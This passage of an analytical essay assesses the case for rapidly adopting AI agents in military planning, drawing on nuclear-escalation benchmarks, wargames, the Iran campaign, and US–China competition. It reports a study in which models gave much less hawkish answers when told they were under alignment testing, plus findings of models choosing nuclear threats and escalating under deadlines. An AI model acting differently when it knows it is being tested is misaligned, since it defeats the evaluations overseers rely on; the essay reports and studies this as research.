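In August 2026, the same two organizations published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a test of newer models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country and the wording, shuffled the answers and asked everything five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, a model could avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of responses. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the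 time.

The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a commander. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might produce very different advice, and a planning agent would not detect this either unless its designers made it repeat the prompt.

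The pattern by country didn't carry over from the earlier test either. The newer models chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States (about 10 percent) and most often when advising North Korea (31 percent). Nuclear questions differ from conventional ones, so this may not be a true reversal. Still, a staff can't assume that a bias found in one model or one kind of crisis will appear in another.

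Jensen and his colleague Yasir Atalan had drawn a stronger conclusion in May, in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Citing what seems to be an earlier version of the nuclear study, they warned about Chinese models in particular and wrote that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time. The August paper puts the figure under 2 percent for every model, and it doesn't attribute the differences to where a model was developed, since ERNIE, the least escalatory model, is Chinese too. Jensen and Atalan's main proposal, that governments test any AI system before using it in a crisis, doesn't depend on the higher figure.

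Single questions can't show how a model behaves as a crisis develops. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear leaders in 21 games, with escalation measured on a scale up to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline to 900 (above the level for threatening strategic nuclear strikes) in games with one. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. But the result is a bad sign for plans to use such models where decisions must be made quickly.

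Tests can also make models look safer than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to order a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, and every model's score dropped. The likelihood of winning had been the most important factor for 17 models, but with the added sentence, civilian deaths became the most important for 12. An official who announced the purpose of a test could therefore approve a model that would give different advice in use, though the result doesn't prove that the models were deceiving anyone. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a critique from a Canadian peace group, raises the same concern about military testing.

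### Human staffs make mistakes too

The best reply to these worries is that human staffs are also unreliable. The students forgot Taiwan on their own, and the supply officers at the staff college missed a fuel shortage that the agent found. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, who were fully in charge, rejected that identification under extreme stress.

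Agents could also give officers more time to think, as they seem to have done at the staff college. Whether this happens in war depends on how commanders use the time they save. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer think the West's decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours are too slow, and they want American forces to act before the enemy does. If agents produce a plan in an hour and the commander acts on it at once, the commander gains no time for judgment. A commander who spent ten hours looking for flaws in the plan would still act much sooner than under the old cycle.

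## Whether the first country to adopt AI agents gains a decisive lead

Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer don't set out their case for hurrying step by step, but it rests on four premises:

1. AI agents will soon cut military planning from days to seconds.
2. Planning that fast will be decisive "at every level of warfare."
3. A country that loses the lead can't win it back.
4. If the United States doesn't take the lead, authoritarian rivals will.

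Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer conclude that the United States must move first. Their argument depends on all four premises. If agents are coming but a lead lasts only a few months, for instance, the United States should still adopt them, but it has time to test them properly first.

### From days to seconds

The essay's opening scene is set on March 22, 2026, which turned out to be in the fourth week of a real American air campaign against Iran. AI was helping to plan the campaign, mainly through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition software marks possible targets, analysts check them, and the system ranks the weapons that could hit each one. A person then orders the strike. Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's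 language model, which seems to have let officers ask questions about the data in ordinary language.

An official at the agency that analyzes satellite imagery for the military said image recognition had raised the number of targets Maven's users could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) reports that adding Claude raised the number to 5,000. Admiral Charles Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, according to DefenseScoop.

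This is the best evidence for the forecast, but it covers a narrower task. Maven is mostly decision-support software, which finds, sorts and suggests before a person decides. A list of targets is also only part of a war plan. The title "Agentic Warfare Is Here" was at least a year early. In April 2026, Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* still described agentic warfare as "next up," something armed forces would adopt over the next few years.

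The Pentagon had made agents a priority by then. In its January 9 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced a project, Agent Network, to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." (The kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it.) The project launched in June. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), the project's agents scan intelligence feeds without waiting for a question and offer commanders targeting options within seconds, but they don't select or strike targets themselves. They are still agents in the essay's sense.

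Thunderforge, which Scale AI leads, is closer to the campaign planning the essay describes. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale won the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft supplying some of the software. By October 2026 the US Pacific and European commands were using it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news item that also promotes a Scale AI e-book, planning teams with AI agents finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups in a test by an unnamed research organization, and their work was at least as good. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising the same e-book, applies the figure to "strategic and operational planning time," although mission analysis is only one step of planning.

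A saving of 36 percent would cut a ten-hour job to about six and a half hours, which is useful but nowhere near seconds. Logistics agents were even less advanced. During the war, technical experts were prototyping apps alongside the staff of US Transportation Command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Jensen and colleagues predicted crisis options in seconds within "the next few years", so they may still be right, and on targeting they were nearly right already.

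### Whether faster planning wins wars

A force that plans faster can act on fresher information and make the enemy respond to a situation that has already changed. In its white paper, Scale AI compares this to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one by the opponent. But the comparison leaves out the time it takes to move forces once a plan is made.

Suppose a ten-day operation takes two days to plan, one to approve and seven to move ships, fuel and ammunition into place. If agents cut the planning to seconds, the operation would still take eight days. Applying the 36 percent saving from the Thunderforge test to all of the planning would shorten the operation by about 17 hours.

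The Iran war suggests this is a real limit. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, while Maven's users could supposedly process 5,000 a day. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, since a processed target may not be worth hitting. But a fifteenfold gap makes it unlikely that a shortage of targets held the campaign back.

Munitions were a tighter constraint. The United States and its partners fired more than 5,000 in the first 96 hours, and stocks of long-range interceptors and precision weapons were soon running low, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank. Experts cited by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) say the United States might run out of key munitions within a week in a war with China. Software that finds targets faster could cause them to run out even sooner.

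Approval also takes time, and some of the steps are worth keeping. Defense One (2026) listed six steps between a commander's request for targets and the orders to aircrews, including a "no strike" list of places such as schools and a lawyer's advice on the consequences of a strike. On the first day of the war, a bomb hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US officials told the New York Times an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The strike shows that a mistake at these steps can kill many civilians, though it doesn't show that AI picked the target.

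Agents might also speed up some of the slower work. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks AI could help with ammunition resupply and with the 72-hour cycle in which staffs plan each day's air missions. That is a good argument for the essay's logistics agents, and a better one than its opening scene. But resupply would still be limited by the number of missiles already built.

David Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel, objected to the essay on different grounds. In National Security Journal's *Agentic Warfare, Yes*, published in July 2025, he argues that war is a contest of wills and that its purpose is to change how people behave. Agents may change how armies fight, but they can't win the trust of a tribal elder in Helmand or inspire a North Korean dissident to resist. Maxwell doesn't oppose AI. He wants the Army to adopt it while putting more into special forces,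 languages and regional expertise. (He spent his career in that field, so he has a stake in the matter too.)

Jensen and colleagues expect an agentic force to act before the enemy can, which would weaken enemy leaders' will to fight by making them doubt their plans and the competence of their planners. Speed did not have that effect in Iran. Over the 39 days of fighting, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and in late June its government was still in power and had a "stranglehold" on the Strait of Hormuz, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026).

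One war can't settle the question. Maven isn't the system the essay predicts, and the campaign might have gone worse without it. But the United States had a large advantage in targeting speed and firepower over a much weaker country and still didn't achieve its aims. That is strong evidence against the claim of an advantage "decisive at every level," because the failure came at the highest level, where military success is supposed to produce a political result.

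### Whether a lead would last

The essay's claim that there would be "no ability to recover lost ground" depends on adversaries first mastering agents, then moving on to artificial general intelligence and eventually to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A lead in today's agents is very different from a lead in superintelligence, and there is much better evidence about the first.

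A lead in today's agents would probably be short because AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons, as Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist, argued in a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. The physics of nuclear weapons has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built one, because the materials are scarce and governments can block access to them. AI researchers publish their methods, and many companies release models that anyone can download and run. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of these open-weight models, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models in early December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) could widen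 the gap, leaving Chinese labs up to nine months behind.

Armed forces take longer to switch AI models than Chinese labs take to catch up. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work to other models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Switching from one American supplier to others would therefore take the Pentagon about twice as long as a Chinese lab takes to catch up.

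Steckler summarizes a theory by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, that the speed of adoption depends on how much an organization has to change as well as on how much money it has. Changing a headquarters, its training and its promotion system is harder than buying a model. Steckler points out that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

If reorganizing is the hard part, that partly supports the essay's claim that the first adopter gains a decisive lead. Rivals can't copy a reorganization by downloading a model, so a country that did it well might keep its lead for years. But the advantage would go to the country that reorganizes best, which may not be the one that starts first.

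Jensen and colleagues write that failing to adapt to agentic warfare would make "horse cavalry fighting tanks" look like good judgment. The history of tanks supports their call for new staffs and doctrine far better than it supports their call to be first. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, and the Treaty of Versailles later barred Germany from having any. In 1940 the Allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but Germany concentrated its tanks in armored divisions with radios, motorized infantry and air support, and France fell in six weeks. Britain's head start didn't help it much because Germany had found a better way to use tanks.

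The best argument that the first country to adopt agents could gain a decisive lead is that the lead doesn't have to last if the war is short. The Allies eventually learned to use tanks well, but France was defeated before it could. A country with a six-month lead in agents could win a war in that time even if it later lost the lead, provided that faster planning really was decisive.

Superintelligence could make being first matter more, because a small lead in AI might compound as better systems help to build still better ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) take seriously the possibility that the United States could pull far ahead, but they doubt that such a lead would give any country permanent dominance. The leader would also have to limit the damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear, which is technically very demanding.

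"Agentic Warfare Is Here" bases its stakes on the race to superintelligence, but its recommendations are about adopting agents in military command. Even if superintelligence does decide the contest, those recommendations would do little to win it. AI companies, chips and electricity would probably matter far more than whether a headquarters had used agents in its exercises.

### What China is doing

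Jensen and colleagues name China as the main rival but cite no Chinese program. There is reasonable evidence that China is organized to adopt military AI quickly. Dotterrer draws on the work of Shannon Vaughn, a fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who thinks the rivalry is more about adoption than technology. China's policy of military-civil fusion means a commercial technique can move into military purchasing, then into larger contracts and experiments with doctrine. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) agrees that America's shortfall is institutional rather than technological, and argues that scarcity pushes its adversaries toward choices that make their forces more lethal.

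There is much less evidence about PLA headquarters. Dotterrer gives no example of an AI system that a Chinese commander uses, and a policy designed for speed doesn't prove that the staffs are fast. The PLA may have as much trouble reorganizing as the Pentagon, or more. The claim that China will take the lead if America hesitates is plausible, but so far it is mostly an inference from how Chinese institutions are supposed to work.

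China is also reportedly preparing to fight an opponent that relies on AI. Steckler mentions training in "counter-AI warfare," in which soldiers learn to corrupt an enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and attack its data centers. The country that adopts agents first therefore also gives its rivals something new to attack. If American planners came to depend on agents before learning to work without them, moving first could leave the United States worse off.

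### Whether the race is a choice

Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer write that agentic warfare is here "whether we welcome it or not." Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, rejected that kind of claim in a summer 2025 article responding to Scale AI's Alexandr Wang, not to this essay. Wang had written in The Economist that armies with AI agents would go from "first strike to decisive victory" before weaker forces knew what was happening. Project Ploughshares replied that agentic warfare is a choice that law, policy and ethics can still shape, and that designers should treat human control as a basic requirement.

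This argument is right about how armed forces use agents, since the government that deploys a machine decides whether it may start countermeasures without approval. It is less convincing on whether to use agents at all, because one country's restraint doesn't bind another. Project Ploughshares admits that the United States and China have little trust in each other and no binding agreement on military AI, and that the main UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, have struggled to produce concrete results.

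Racing to be first also has dangers. Patell and Guest argue that if rivals believed, rightly or wrongly, that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI, they might attack to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. Patell and Guest are also writing about AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and faster mission analysis would not lead anyone to start a war.

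But the language around military AI blurs that distinction. The essay goes from logistics software to superintelligence in a few paragraphs. The Pentagon's January memo calls for "Military AI Dominance" and tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A Chinese planner could reasonably read this as a bid for the kind of power Patell and Guest describe. A rival that believes the essay's claim of a permanent lead has a stronger motive to stop the United States from getting one.

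### Is the threat existential?

Jensen has since taken a much calmer view of the stakes. In the essay, he and his coauthors called the consequences of losing the lead "existential for the West" and warned of authoritarian control over "all life." Nine months later, he and Erica Lonergan of Columbia University argued for restraint in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. They wrote that "China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat," because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States safe, and they expected several centers of power in the coming decades.

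The two positions are more compatible than they first seem. The essay is mostly about how to organize a military and the restraint report is about what to use it for, so a country can want efficient headquarters and still avoid wars. Lonergan and Jensen also want the United States to strive for global leadership in AI, and they hope algorithms can replace some intelligence officers and allow a smaller, cheaper force. This is close to the essay's vision of small staffs working with agents.

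The claims about stakes can't both be true, though. If a lost lead means permanent subjugation, China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat, and nuclear weapons and economic strength won't be enough to counter it. Jensen may have changed his mind, or his coauthors may have written the essay's most dramatic lines. The restraint report is more persuasive here because it gives a reason for thinking the United States is secure, while "Agentic Warfare Is Here" moves from faster planning to world domination without explaining why nuclear deterrence would fail.

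A government that believes its survival depends on adopting AI agents first will accept unreliable ones and skip some testing, while a government that expects several AI powers to coexist can run the wargames Jensen and Strohmeyer proposed before it reorganizes its headquarters.
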